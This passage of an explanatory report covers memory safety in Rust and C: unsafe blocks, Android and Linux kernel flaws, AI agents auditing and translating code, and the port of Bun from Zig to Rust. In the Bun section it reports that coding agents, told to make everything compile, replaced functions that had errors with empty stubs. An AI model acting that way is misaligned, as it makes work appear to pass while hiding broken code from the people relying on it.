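Now suppose a programmer deletes the `assert!` line and a caller passes 8 for the six-item list. The left slice now has a recorded length of 8. Later, in another file, an ordinary line of safe code sets `left[7]` to zero. Rust compares 7 with the recorded length, treats it as in range, and writes to memory beyond the end of the list. Someone reading that file would find no mistake in it, even though one of its lines corrupts memory.

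Safe code can also undermine an unsafe block. Rust's growable list type, `Vec`, stores its length, and its unsafe code relies on that length being correct. A safe assignment that set the length too high would let later reads run past the end of the list. To prevent this, the length field is private, so the compiler lets only code in the same module (a named group of functions and types) change it. A reviewer therefore has to check the whole module, including its safe code.

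### Android's 4%

The 4% of Android's Rust code that is in unsafe blocks amounts to about 200,000 lines. At the rate of memory vulnerabilities per line that Google reports for its C and C++ code, those lines would contain about 200, but Google has found one.

That flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library for AVIF images, and Google fixed it before release. Vander Stoep reports that Android's memory allocator, Scudo, had also made it impossible to exploit. Scudo surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no code may touch, so the overflow caused a crash instead of silent corruption. The crash report did not clearly show that an overflow was responsible, which slowed the diagnosis. Not every Android manufacturer uses Scudo, and Google wants to make it mandatory.

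Vander Stoep suggests three reasons why unsafe Rust is safer than C: most of Rust's checks still apply, wrapping unsafe code lets reviewers reason about one module at a time, and reviewers look harder at code marked unsafe. He admits that Google doesn't know how much each contributes.

The comparison of 200 with one probably overstates Rust's advantage. Suppose C and C++ averaged only 50 vulnerabilities per million lines, and people had found 39% of the flaws in the young Rust code so far. If unsafe Rust were as vulnerable as C and C++, Google should then know of about four vulnerabilities in the unsafe blocks, and there would be a 10% chance of finding one or none. On those assumptions, the data can't show that a line of unsafe Rust is safer than a line of C.

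The case for containment holds without that claim. Even if unsafe lines were as dangerous as C, the code as a whole would have only about one twenty-fifth as many memory errors as C, because only one line in 25 is unsafe. A weakness in the evidence is that Google counts vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that someone found and that matter for Android. That count can miss unsound functions that no program on the phone calls in a harmful way.

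### When the wrapper is wrong

Rust's standard library is among the language's most closely examined code, and it contains many unsafe blocks. The flaws that Bae reported from Microsoft's FORGE Lab in November 2026 show how such code fails. The lab found them with an AI vulnerability scanner called Hyenas, and Bae sorts them into three patterns of misplaced trust. The examples below are simplified and are not the lab's own cases.

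Some unsafe code relies on other code not to panic. For example, a library function might remove items from a list using a test supplied by the caller. While the function moves items along, the list may briefly contain two copies of the same item. If the caller's test panics then, Rust cleans up by freeing everything in the list, which frees the same memory twice.

Another pattern is relying on code the library's user provides. A library might get an item count from a caller's data source, reserve exactly enough memory for that many items, and then write them without checking that they fit. The data source can be written in safe Rust and still return the wrong count.

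The remaining pattern is trust in the underlying system. A library might ask the operating system to fill a buffer and accept the number of bytes it reports without checking that number against the buffer's size. Bae concludes that panics and caller-supplied code remain difficult even though specialists know both patterns well, and that flaws at the system boundary have only now become possible to address.

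Wrappers around C libraries fail more often, because their authors have to express another language's unwritten rules in Rust's types. Momeu and Sen give an example from a package for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines. In shortened form, the program does this:

```rust
let first = session.auth_methods("root")?;
let second = session.auth_methods("root")?;
println!("{first}");
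```

Each call returns text stored in a buffer that the C library frees at the next call. By the last line, `first` points to freed memory. The program compiles because the wrapper declares that the method only reads the session, and the borrow checker allows several readers at once. If the wrapper had declared that the method needs write access, the compiler would have rejected the second call while `first` was still in use.

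Momeu and Sen had AI agents search for such errors in 16 wrappers, including those for the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite, and in three packages that use them. The agents found 213 flaws that cause undefined behaviour, at a median cost of under $50 per audit. Momeu and Sen reported 78 findings to maintainers, who have fixed 24, including uses of freed memory in the OpenSSL wrapper's certificate checking. The total somewhat overstates the current danger, because it includes violations of Rust's rules on overlapping references that don't corrupt memory with today's compilers.

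These counts are not comparable with counts for C. When a C library function corrupts memory because the caller passed a wrong length, the function is working as documented and the caller is blamed, but Rust programmers treat the same behavior in a safe function as a defect in the library. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against judging the two languages by their numbers of CVEs for a similar reason. Rust's stricter standard produces more reports, but it also makes clear exactly where maintainers need to make the repair.

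### Rust in the Linux kernel

Containment is especially hard in the kernel, where Rust drivers sit on top of millions of lines of C. Android's version of Linux 6.12 was the first Android kernel to support Rust, and it included Android's first production Rust driver. In December 2025, the Linux project recorded its first CVE for Rust code, CVE-2025-68260. The flaw was in the Rust version of Binder, which passes messages between Android's processes.

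Binder kept a linked list of notifications to send when a process died. Removing an item from such a list changes the pointers in its neighbours, so no other thread may touch those pointers at the same time. The removal was in an unsafe block, with a written justification that an item was always either in this list or in no list. But another function took the lock that protected the list, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock, and then worked through the temporary list. Meanwhile, another thread could remove one of the same items, so both threads could change the same pointers at once. This corrupted memory and could crash the kernel.

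Moving a list needs no unsafe code. The mistake was in how safe lines in one function interacted with an unsafe line in another. `Vec` has the same kind of dependency, because its unsafe code relies on safe code to keep the length field correct. Rust's `unsafe` marking helped people find the cause by narrowing where they had to look, but it didn't prevent the error.

Momeu and Sen also ran their agents on the Rust layer that wraps the kernel's C interfaces and found 11 flaws that cause undefined behaviour. Drivers build on this layer, so an error in it can affect several of them.

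### How well AI writes unsafe code

How often models write unsafe code depends mostly on the task. It is rare in self-contained programs. In *AdaTrans*, only 1.19% of the working programs translated from C contained an unsafe block. Models use it much more freely in code close to the operating system. *Heimdall* (2026) covers the translation of eBPF programs (small programs that run inside the Linux kernel) and describes unsafe workarounds as the models' default. Nearly half of 152 translations read a shared setting through a raw memory operation although a typed, safe method was available. Ten used raw kernel calls or fixed-size string reads, which brought back the dangers of the C version.

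Nobody required those models to use unsafe code, so a rule or an automatic check could have prevented much of it. Agents can also remove unnecessary unsafe code afterwards. In one audit by Momeu and Sen, Claude Opus 5.5 looked only for such code in `git2`, a wrapper around the Git library libgit2. In 56 minutes, and for $13.48, it produced 28 patches that removed 85 uses of the `unsafe` keyword, and the package still passed its tests.

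Where unsafe code is necessary, the best evidence on its quality comes from *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026), in which agents wrote new Rust wrappers for libgit2 and FFmpeg. With one developer supervising, the agents wrapped about 42% of libgit2's public interface in 52 hours and 43% of FFmpeg's in 59 hours, for a little over $2,000 each. Unsafe blocks made up 16.6% of the code in both, and almost all of that unsafe code was behind safe functions.

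Other agents then reviewed the work and found 8 defects in the libgit2 wrapper and 13 in the FFmpeg one that caused undefined behaviour reachable from Rust. The agents that wrote the code had already tested it with sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer. The wrappers cover 435 and 503 C functions respectively, which works out to about one such defect for every 40 to 55 functions. The reviewers fixed them all but may have missed others.

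People do not clearly write safer wrappers. Momeu and Sen's agents found 36 distinct causes of undefined behaviour in the human-written `git2`. That package covers more of the library, and agents audited it 24 times, so the totals don't show which wrapper is safer. A fair comparison would run the same audits on both. Momeu and colleagues also point to a safe function in a human-written FFmpeg wrapper that accepts any address and later reads from it.

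Evidence on whether AI can recognise unsound code looks contradictory. In *RUSTMIZAN* (2026), four recent models judged whether 173 Rust programs, derived from 42 real memory-safety CVEs, were vulnerable. They were right 56% to 65% of the time. Always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 55%, because 95 of the programs were vulnerable. The models were even worse at identifying the faulty lines. But Momeu and Sen report that a judging model rated only one of their agents' 838 findings false.

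The tasks explain much of the difference. An agent that audits a package can report only the flaws it is sure of, so it can raise few false alarms and still miss other flaws. In *RUSTMIZAN*, the model had to judge every program, including versions where the maintainers had already fixed the flaw. The models also differed, and newer ones did better on *RUSTMIZAN*'s harder task of locating faulty lines. AI is currently more useful for finding some unsound code than for certifying that none remains.

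### Controls on unsafe code

The simplest control is a one-line ban on unsafe code, `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which code further down in the package can't override. Androutsopoulos and Bianchi cite earlier research that found about one in four Rust projects uses unsafe code, so most projects could add the line without changing anything else. An agent could still delete the line, so a team that relies on the ban should enforce it in a build step that the agent can't edit.

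The ban covers only the package that contains the line, not the libraries the package calls. The SSH program that read freed memory had this ban. Developers who want wider protection have to find out which of their dependencies contain unsafe code and who has examined them.

The ban also assumes that the compiler is correct. An issue filed in October 2026 showed that an 11-year-old flaw in the borrow checker lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust project says that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*). *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026), published in December, tests ways to find flaws that don't cause obvious crashes. Its researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and it produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory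 through a compiler bug more than seven years old (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*).

Programmers had used the compiler for years without these holes becoming widely known, which suggests that ordinary code rarely runs into them. Someone who wants to break the rules has easier methods. On Linux, for example, a safe program can open a special file that represents its own memory and write to it. Forbidding unsafe code protects well against mistakes, including an agent's, but it does not make hostile code safe to run.

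When a package needs unsafe code, its programmers usually write down why that code is correct. The documentation of an unsafe function lists the conditions a caller must meet, and a comment beginning `SAFETY:` above each unsafe block explains why they hold there. Clippy can reject blocks without one. For `split`, the comment would say that `mid` is at most `len`, so the two slices are in bounds and do not overlap.

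A comment helps only if its reasoning is correct, as the Binder flaw showed. Even the standard library's safety conditions were incomplete, and Rao, Tian and colleagues (2025) corrected the descriptions of 23 of its functions in *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust*. Agents in Momeu and Sen's study seldom examined such conditions unless instructed to. In *RUSTMIZAN*, misleading comments and names also reduced models' accuracy in locating faulty lines by about 27%. Human and AI reviewers should therefore test the reasoning in a comment before relying on it.

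Miri, an interpreter for Rust programs, can do some of that testing. It reports undefined behaviour as a program runs, including violations of Rust's reference rules that ordinary sanitizers don't check for. Programs run orders of magnitude slower in Miri than when compiled. Like any tool that checks a program as it runs, Miri can detect only errors that the tests trigger. If `split` lacked its assertion, Miri would report the error in a test with `mid` at 8 but not in one with `mid` at 4.

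Miri is also weakest at the wrappers around C code. It runs C code only in an experimental mode, and doesn't check that code for memory errors. Even so, *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (McCormack and colleagues, 2024) found 46 instances of undefined or undesirable behaviour in 37 libraries by running their existing tests in an extended version of Miri. Sanitizers can follow a program from Rust into C but do not check Rust's own rules, so careful teams use both sanitizers and Miri. Agents need to be told explicitly to do the same. In Momeu and Sen's study, Claude Opus 5.5 attached a sanitizer report to only three of its 99 findings when it had no instructions to supply evidence.

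Fuzzing can create inputs that programmers did not think to test. Androutsopoulos and Bianchi used a language model to write programs that call a library's safe functions in many combinations, then fuzzed those programs. In 27 packages, they found 20 known memory errors and six new ones. One error, in code that inserts a row into a grid, appeared in seconds when the program created the grid one way, but could take more than five hours to appear when it created the grid another way.

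A model checker can find errors without depending on particular test inputs. Kani, developed by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), translates a function into a logical problem and searches for any input that breaks a rule. It would find the error in `split` without the assertion because it considers every value of `mid`. This works well for simple code, but code with many interlinked pointers needs tools such as VeriFast, where a person writes down which memory each part of the program controls and the tool checks the proof.

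The largest such effort is a contest that the Rust Foundation and AWS launched in November 2024 to verify the standard library, which has about 34,000 functions. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, contributors wrote 725 Kani checks by hand before progress levelled off around October 2025. A new tool then generated 16,748 checks automatically, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, or 71%. Only 5,771 of the generated checks concern unsafe functions or safe functions that wrap unsafe code, where proofs are most useful. The checks cover out-of-bounds accesses, invalid pointers, uninitialised memory and arithmetic overflow in unsafe code, but not data races, so they would not have caught the flaw in Binder.

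## Can AI move existing C and C++ code into a safe language?

AI agents can now translate a large program into Rust in days, if the program has thorough tests to check the result against. In May 2026, agents ported Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days, at a list price of about $165,000. Two months later, the Rust version still had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. The port also introduced 19 known bugs, which have all been fixed. Research systems that translate C handle single files fairly well but are less reliable on whole projects.

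### What C does not record

These two C declarations leave out most of what a Rust programmer would need to know:

```c
int sum(const int *a, int n);
void add_tag(struct post *p, char *tag);
```

Nothing in C connects `n` to the array `a`. Most readers would guess that `n` is the array's length, but it could equally be the number of items to add up from the start of a longer array. The second function is harder to interpret because it might copy the tag's text, store the pointer and rely on the caller to keep the text alive, or take over the memory and free it later. C programmers declare all three versions the same way. In Rust, a function that copies the text takes a reference (`&str`), one that takes over the memory takes an owned string (`String`), and one that stores a reference has to declare that the text outlives the post.

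To choose correctly, a translator has to read the function, all its callers and the code that eventually deletes a post. *AdaTrans* gives an example of what happens when a model doesn't. A C program reads words one at a time, copies each into its own heap block and keeps the addresses in an array. Models tend to translate the array as a list of references, which the compiler rejects because Rust would free each word at the end of each pass through the loop while the list still refers to it. The fix is a list that owns its strings, but the models often changed how the program read its input instead, or deliberately leaked the memory to keep the references valid.

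C++ programmers record more about ownership than C programmers do, for example with smart pointers, which automatically free the memory they own. But C++ has features with no direct counterpart in Rust, such as class inheritance. The research systems below all start from C.

### Translating by rule and by model

The most widely used automatic translator, c2rust, applies fixed rules to the syntax of a C program and makes no attempt to work out ownership or lengths. In simplified form, it would turn `sum` into this:

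```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn sum(a: *const i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut total = 0;
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        total += *a.offset(i as isize);
        i += 1;
    }
    total
}
```

c2rust turns every C pointer into a raw pointer, so the translation behaves like the original and keeps its memory errors. In the *AdaTrans* comparison, 97.94% of the lines c2rust produced were unsafe. A programmer debugging crashes in OpenJPEG, an image decoder written in C, reported that the c2rust version crashed at the same place.

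Other tools apply further rules to c2rust's output, and *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Laertes turns raw pointers into references and uses the compiler's errors to correct its attempts, but it skips any pointer that the program does arithmetic on. Crown works out which pointers own their memory by solving logical constraints. CRUSTS applies 220 rewriting rules, 22 of which only approximate the original behaviour. These tools can't replace a C idiom with its Rust equivalent unless somebody has already written a rule for it.

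A language model can guess what `sum` is for and write it the way a Rust programmer would:

```rust
fn sum(a: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    a.iter().sum()
}
```

This version can't read out of bounds, because a slice carries its own length, but it always adds up the whole slice. If a C caller passed 3 for an array of five items to total the first three, the translator also has to change that call to `sum(&a[..3])`. If the translator passes the whole array instead, the program compiles but returns the wrong total. Translation by rule therefore preserves the program's behaviour and its memory-safety risks, while translation by model removes most of those risks but may change the behaviour.

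### From single files to whole projects

*AdaTrans* reports tests of a translation system on 104 programming-contest problems, each solved by one self-contained C file. On average, 95.51% of the translations compiled and 81.09% gave the right output on machine-generated tests. The strongest earlier model-based tool managed about 21% on the same problems. The system used gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old by current standards. By the paper's estimate, gpt-4o-mini would have solved about 71% of the problems at least once in 100 unaided attempts, so repeated attempts alone would achieve much of the result.

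Whole projects are harder to translate because changing one function's signature affects every function that calls it. Sim and colleagues also ran EvoC2Rust, a system designed for whole projects, on seven programs from GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. None of the seven translations compiled.

Their own system, Encrust, combines both methods. It starts from c2rust's output, which already works, and has a model write a safe version of one function at a time. The old name and signature stay behind as a thin wrapper. For `sum`, with the model's version renamed `sum_safe`, it might look like this:

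```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn sum(a: *const i32, n: i32) -> i32 {
    let items = std::slice::from_raw_parts(a, n as usize);
    sum_safe(items)
}
```

Functions that Encrust has not yet translated keep calling `sum` with a raw pointer. After each replacement, Encrust compiles the whole program and runs all its tests. If either step fails repeatedly, it restores the unsafe original. Once it has tried every function, it redirects the calls to the safe versions and removes the wrappers. An agent then works on problems that span several files, such as global variables that any function can change.

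It is easy to make mistakes when converting between C's conventions and Rust's. C code often passes a null pointer with a length of zero. The original `sum` would return 0 in that case, but the simplified wrapper above would have undefined behaviour, because `from_raw_parts` requires a non-null pointer even for an empty slice.

| Translation system | Code translated | Compiled | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
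| *AdaTrans* | 104 single-file contest programs | 95.5% | 81.1% |
| Seven models that could read compiler errors (Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues) | C libraries | 81% | 50% |
| EvoC2Rust | seven Coreutils programs | none | none |
| Encrust | seven Coreutils programs and eight libraries, 197,706 lines in all | all | all |

Encrust got a perfect score partly because it restores the original code whenever a translation fails, which keeps its output working but leaves some unsafe code in it. The eight libraries came without tests, so Sim and colleagues generated 1,000 inputs for each by fuzzing. A translated library can match the original on all of these and still differ on others.

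### Why Bun left Zig

Bun runs, builds and tests JavaScript programs outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in Zig in 2021. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. The fullest account of Bun's port to Rust is his own *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He therefore has an interest in how both Bun and the model are seen.

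Sumner lists 13 examples of bugs that the team fixed in the last Zig version. Four were uses of memory after it had been freed, two were out-of-bounds accesses, one was a double free, one was a race between threads, and five were memory leaks. Much of the trouble came from combining the JavaScript engine's garbage collection with Zig's manual memory management. For example, Bun may have to run the user's JavaScript to convert a value when it sends a network message. If that JavaScript releases the buffer that holds the message, Bun then sends memory it no longer owns.

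The team already ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change. In its rewrite plan, excerpted in *TWiR quote of the week*, it classified the last 150 changes merged into Bun. Of these, 108 involved memory errors or missing cleanup, and 75 fixed code that would not have compiled under Rust's rules. About a third of the 150 fixed leaks where memory was not freed on an error path. Such leaks are not memory errors, but Rust's automatic freeing prevents most of them. The team made these counts to argue for the move.

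Zig is an easier starting point than C. Zig programmers normally pass arrays as slices that carry their lengths, so the translator mostly had to recover ownership and lifetimes.

### How the agents did it

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust, which produced a porting guide of about 600 lines. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of its rules, including one that forbids using raw pointers only to silence the borrow checker.

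To fill in the missing ownership information, agents then traced how the code used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents challenged each proposal, and the results went into a file for later agents to consult.

After a trial on three files, Sumner set the agents to work on all 1,448. Up to 64 instances of Claude ran at once. One instance translated a file, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. Together they wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Once the program compiled, they reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the result on 14 May, when all of Bun's tests passed on all six platforms. On Linux the tests made almost 1.4 million checks, and the team had skipped or deleted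 none of them. The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version.

The agents also made mistakes that Sumner had to catch. Early on, they ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, when he told them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Each time, he corrected the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

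The reviewing agents saw only the change, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One of them caught a mistake in how the translated code used libuv, a C library. The code handed libuv a block of memory to be closed. The library finishes closing on a later turn of its event loop, but Rust freed the block as soon as its owner went out of scope. The library would therefore have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because the borrow checker doesn't track how long a C library keeps a pointer.

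At Anthropic's list prices, the port cost about $165,000, or 31 cents for each of the 535,496 lines of Zig. That figure excludes Sumner's own time and the cleanup after the merge. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. Gergely thinks others could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and the budget to spend heavily on an uncertain result.

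### Bugs that passed every test

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In shortened form, one line changed like this:

```
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);          // Zig
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(&file)? == expected);    // Rust
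```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program adds the file in every build. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds, along with everything inside it, so the released program never added the file. As a result, some web pages failed to update while developers were editing them. The test builds behaved correctly, and neither the compiler nor the agents that compared the two versions caught the error.

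Another regression shows the benefit of Rust's checks. An agent had left a placeholder block size of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. Large projects then hit a limit on the number of file names, which exposed an old off-by-one error that the agents had copied from Zig. The Rust version panicked instead of writing past the end of an array. Zig can also check bounds, but Bun had kept those checks only on Windows and turned them off on macOS and Linux. Turning them on there would have stopped this kind of error without a new language, but it would not have stopped uses of freed memory.

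### The unsafe code that remains

In July, about 27,000 of the port's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks, a share Sumner rounds to 4%. Most of the blocks are a single line, typically a pointer received from C++ or a call to a C library. The share is close to Android's, but Android's developers designed new components around safe interfaces, while Bun's agents translated code that had no such boundaries. Rust's compiler also doesn't check Bun's C++, which made up about a fifth of its code before the port, or the large C and C++ libraries Bun embeds, such as the database SQLite and Apple's JavaScript engine.

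Within days of the merge, a bug report on GitHub showed that safe code in the port could cause undefined behaviour. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes the steps, which come to roughly this:

```rust
let bytes: Box<[u8]> = Box::new(*b"notes.txt");
let path = PathString::init(&bytes);
drop(bytes);
println!("{:?}", path.slice());
```

`PathString` stores the address of the text but discards how long the text will live. The last line therefore reads freed memory, although the program contains no `unsafe` keyword. The compiler accepts it because the functions inside `PathString` are wrongly declared safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that the proposed fix was to mark `init` as unsafe, which makes callers responsible for keeping the text alive.

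The same mistake is possible in the Zig version, but Zig programmers don't expect the compiler to prevent it. A Rust programmer who sees no `unsafe` keyword will assume the call is harmless. The report doesn't show that any code in Bun misused `PathString` in this way, and the port had not yet shipped in a stable release.

The report relied on Miri, which the team later began running on a growing part of the code. But Miri can catch a flaw like this only if a test drops the text too early.

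A week after the merge, the team published Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), an AI-generated report that counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code. The first repair on its list was to correct functions wrongly marked safe. On 8 July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. He expects the number to fall as the team rewrites the port in a more typical Rust style. Until then, the compiler protects the translated code less fully than new safe code.

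### Was the language the problem?

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, replied in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the day after Sumner's account appeared. Bun had donated $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, and the donations stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. Kelley argues that projects eliminate bugs mainly by spending engineering time on them, as the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, did. He says Bun's team rushed from feature to feature and that Bun's code horrified the Zig team.

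Sumner partly agrees. He writes that other Zig users don't have Bun's bugs, but he blames Bun's mixture of manual memory management and garbage collection. The 150 changes also complicate Kelley's argument, because Bun's team was already spending much of its effort fixing these bugs one by one after they appeared. A safe language's compiler would have rejected half of them in advance. A slower, more careful team might have avoided them in Zig, but Bun's team lacked that discipline.

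Kelley also asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust when they could not catch the memory bugs in the Zig code. The tests were better suited to the port than this suggests, because a port only has to reproduce the old behaviour, and a bug in both versions is not a translation error. But the 19 regressions show he is right that the tests were incomplete. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since other agents reviewed every line and Sumner read much of the code, though no human read all of it.

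Sumner and Kelley also disagree about what the port achieved and how Bun was tested. Sumner reports that Bun became 2% to 5% faster, which he attributes to optimising Rust and C++ code together. Kelley points out that Zig offers the same optimisation. He also says that the work to shrink the program had nothing to do with Rust, which is partly right. According to Sumner, the port alone saved 3.8 to 6.8 MB, and the team then found further savings that did not depend on the language. Sumner writes that Bun already fuzzed its code around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him that it did no fuzzing.

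### Since the release

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, well before that version's official release. Willison confirmed this by searching the installed program for the names of Rust source files, and found 563.

The official release took longer than the port. Sumner first announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July, then postponed it repeatedly. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a developer who had used Bun for years complained of broken promises, more than 5,000 open change requests and a codebase written mostly by bots. He doubted that a port with so many unsafe blocks had delivered the memory safety used to justify it.

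Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August. Sumner and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the release fixed more than 2,900 issues and cut memory use by up to 35%. Neither figure measures the effect of Rust, because the release includes ten months of other work, including a change of memory allocator. In a narrower and more informative comparison from July, building a 60-file project 2,000 times in one process used 6,745 MB in the last Zig version and 609 MB in the Rust version, because the Zig version leaked about 3 MB per build. The team had tried to fix this leak in Zig but had not been confident enough to merge the change.

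Some evidence comes from companies that use Bun. Prisma, which makes database software, found that Bun's pool of database connections stopped working when a paused server resumed, and that the Rust version did not have this problem. Bun had been counting dead connections as live, which is a logic error, so something other than the change of language probably fixed it. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs, announced on 30 October that customers could choose to run their jobs on Bun 1.4.4, which it also uses for its own supporting code.

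Repairs have continued at a steady pace. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixes on 10 October. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) mentions security advisories later that month and names two of the fixes, to a data-compression library and a list of trusted certificates. Neither fix is evidence about memory errors in the translated code. The most useful measurement would repeat the count of 150 changes on those merged since August. If the port has worked as intended, the share involving memory errors should be well below the earlier level.

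### Comparing the old program with the new

Bun's developers had more than a million checks to run, but many old C libraries have few tests or none. Differential fuzzing can partly make up for missing tests by running the original and the translation on the same machine-generated inputs and reporting any difference in their behaviour. Nobody has to write down the correct results, because the original program's behaviour is the reference.

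Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Google checked the result by differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on the same generated inputs and compares their outputs. Image decoders suit this method because they take a single file as input and their outputs, such as the image's size and pixels, are easy to compare. They are also good candidates for translation because they process files from strangers.

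Runtime Verification, a company that checks software mathematically, went further with part of the Linux kernel. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the code that reads a USB camera's list of video formats. This code had two memory vulnerabilities, in 2008 and 2024, and attackers used the later one to unlock phones. The code goes through the camera's data once to count the formats, allocates memory for that number, and goes through the data again to write them. In the 2024 flaw, the second pass could write more entries than the first had counted.

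With AI help at every stage, the team copied the original C out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust and fuzzed the C and Rust together. After one correction, the two versions behaved identically on 54,019 inputs, which exercised 93% of the branches in the code. To check that the method could detect the 2024 flaw, the team put the flaw back into both versions. The C version wrote out of bounds, and the Rust version panicked.

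Fuzzing can't detect a bug that both versions share, and the team came across one. The code calculates the size of a video frame by multiplying bits per pixel by width by height and dividing by 8, using 32-bit numbers. If a camera reports 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192, the product is exactly 2³², which is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to zero, so the driver records a frame size of zero instead of 512 MB. The Rust version reproduced this behaviour, so the fuzzer found no mismatch once the team compiled the C with the kernel's own settings. The team noticed the problem because an earlier build of the C with different settings had produced a mismatch. The wrong size can't corrupt memory, but it can make the camera fail, or crash kernels that treat warnings as fatal. The team has since sent patches to the Linux maintainers.

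The last stage was a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Tools converted the Rust code into Lean, and the team proved that it has no undefined behaviour on any input, which safe Rust already mostly guarantees. It is harder to prove that the code never panics on valid data. The team has proved the central part of that claim, that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass writes, but has not finished the complete proof.

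A proof covers every input, including those no fuzzer would try, but it proves only the property people chose to state. Proving that the code doesn't panic would not have revealed the wrong frame size. The proof also depends on the conversion from Rust to Lean being correct, and it doesn't cover the rest of the kernel. People can also state the wrong property. An AI prover found a counterexample to one of this team's lemmas, which had looked obviously true.

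### Paying for translation

Two American initiatives aim to translate C on a much larger scale. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in 2024. It seeks automatic translation that matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code, which would rule out output like c2rust's. One university team received about $5 million to combine language models that propose Rust code with formal methods that check it.

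IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a "Great Refactor", in which a dedicated organisation would rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, concentrating on those with few resources and a history of severe vulnerabilities. IFP argues that AI is giving attackers automated tools for finding these flaws, but could also translate the code cheaply.

At Bun's 31 cents per line, translating a library of 100,000 lines would cost roughly $31,000 at list price, which is small compared with the damage one serious vulnerability can cause. But Bun had an expert in charge and more than a million checks, and the libraries in IFP's plan would often have neither. All eight libraries in the Encrust study came without tests. For such libraries, people would have to pay for fuzzing, proofs and expert review as well as tokens, and somebody would have to maintain the translated code, including adding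 later fixes from the C original.

The benefit also varies with the age of the code. Flaws become rarer in old code as people fix them, which is why Android's developers left most of their old code alone. Bun was a better candidate for a complete port because its code was only five years old and still changing quickly. Among older C libraries, the best candidates are probably small parsers of untrusted data, like the camera code, because their behaviour is easy to compare before and after the port and attackers can exploit an old flaw from outside.

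Even a large rewriting programme would leave some C and C++ in place. In *Memory Safety at Scale* (Rebert, 2026), an engineer who works on memory safety at Google expects parts of the kernel and many open-source libraries to remain in those languages after a "big rewrite". Operating systems, firmware and just-in-time compilation engines, such as Chrome's V8, would still depend on operations that no language can check.

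## Can C and C++ be made safe enough without changing language?

Much C and C++ code will stay in those languages for years, so its owners need other ways to prevent memory errors. Methods that barely slow a program prevent only some of these errors. Bounds checks in the C++ standard library slowed Google's services by only 0.3% on average, but they do little to stop a program from using memory after freeing it. The Fil-C compiler stops most errors of both kinds, but typically makes a program about four times slower. AI now finds flaws in C code much faster than people did, and attackers can use it too.

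### Bounds checks in the standard library

C++ programmers often keep a list in a `std::vector`, a growable array from the language's standard library:

```cpp
std::vector<int> prices(8);
int p = prices[i];
```

If `i` is 8, an ordinary build reads whatever is in memory after the list. A hardened library checks `i` first, as Rust does, and stops the program if it is out of range. Developers get the check by recompiling with a different setting. The LLVM project's library, libc++, offers several levels of checking. LLVM recommends the "fast" level for most projects because its checks add little enough overhead for use in finished products.

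Google turned these checks on in Chrome in 2022 and later made them the default on the servers behind Search, Gmail and YouTube. In November 2024 Google reported that they caused an average slowdown of 0.30%. The checks had exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old. As developers fixed them, segmentation faults (crashes caused by access to forbidden memory) fell by 30%. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played the attackers.

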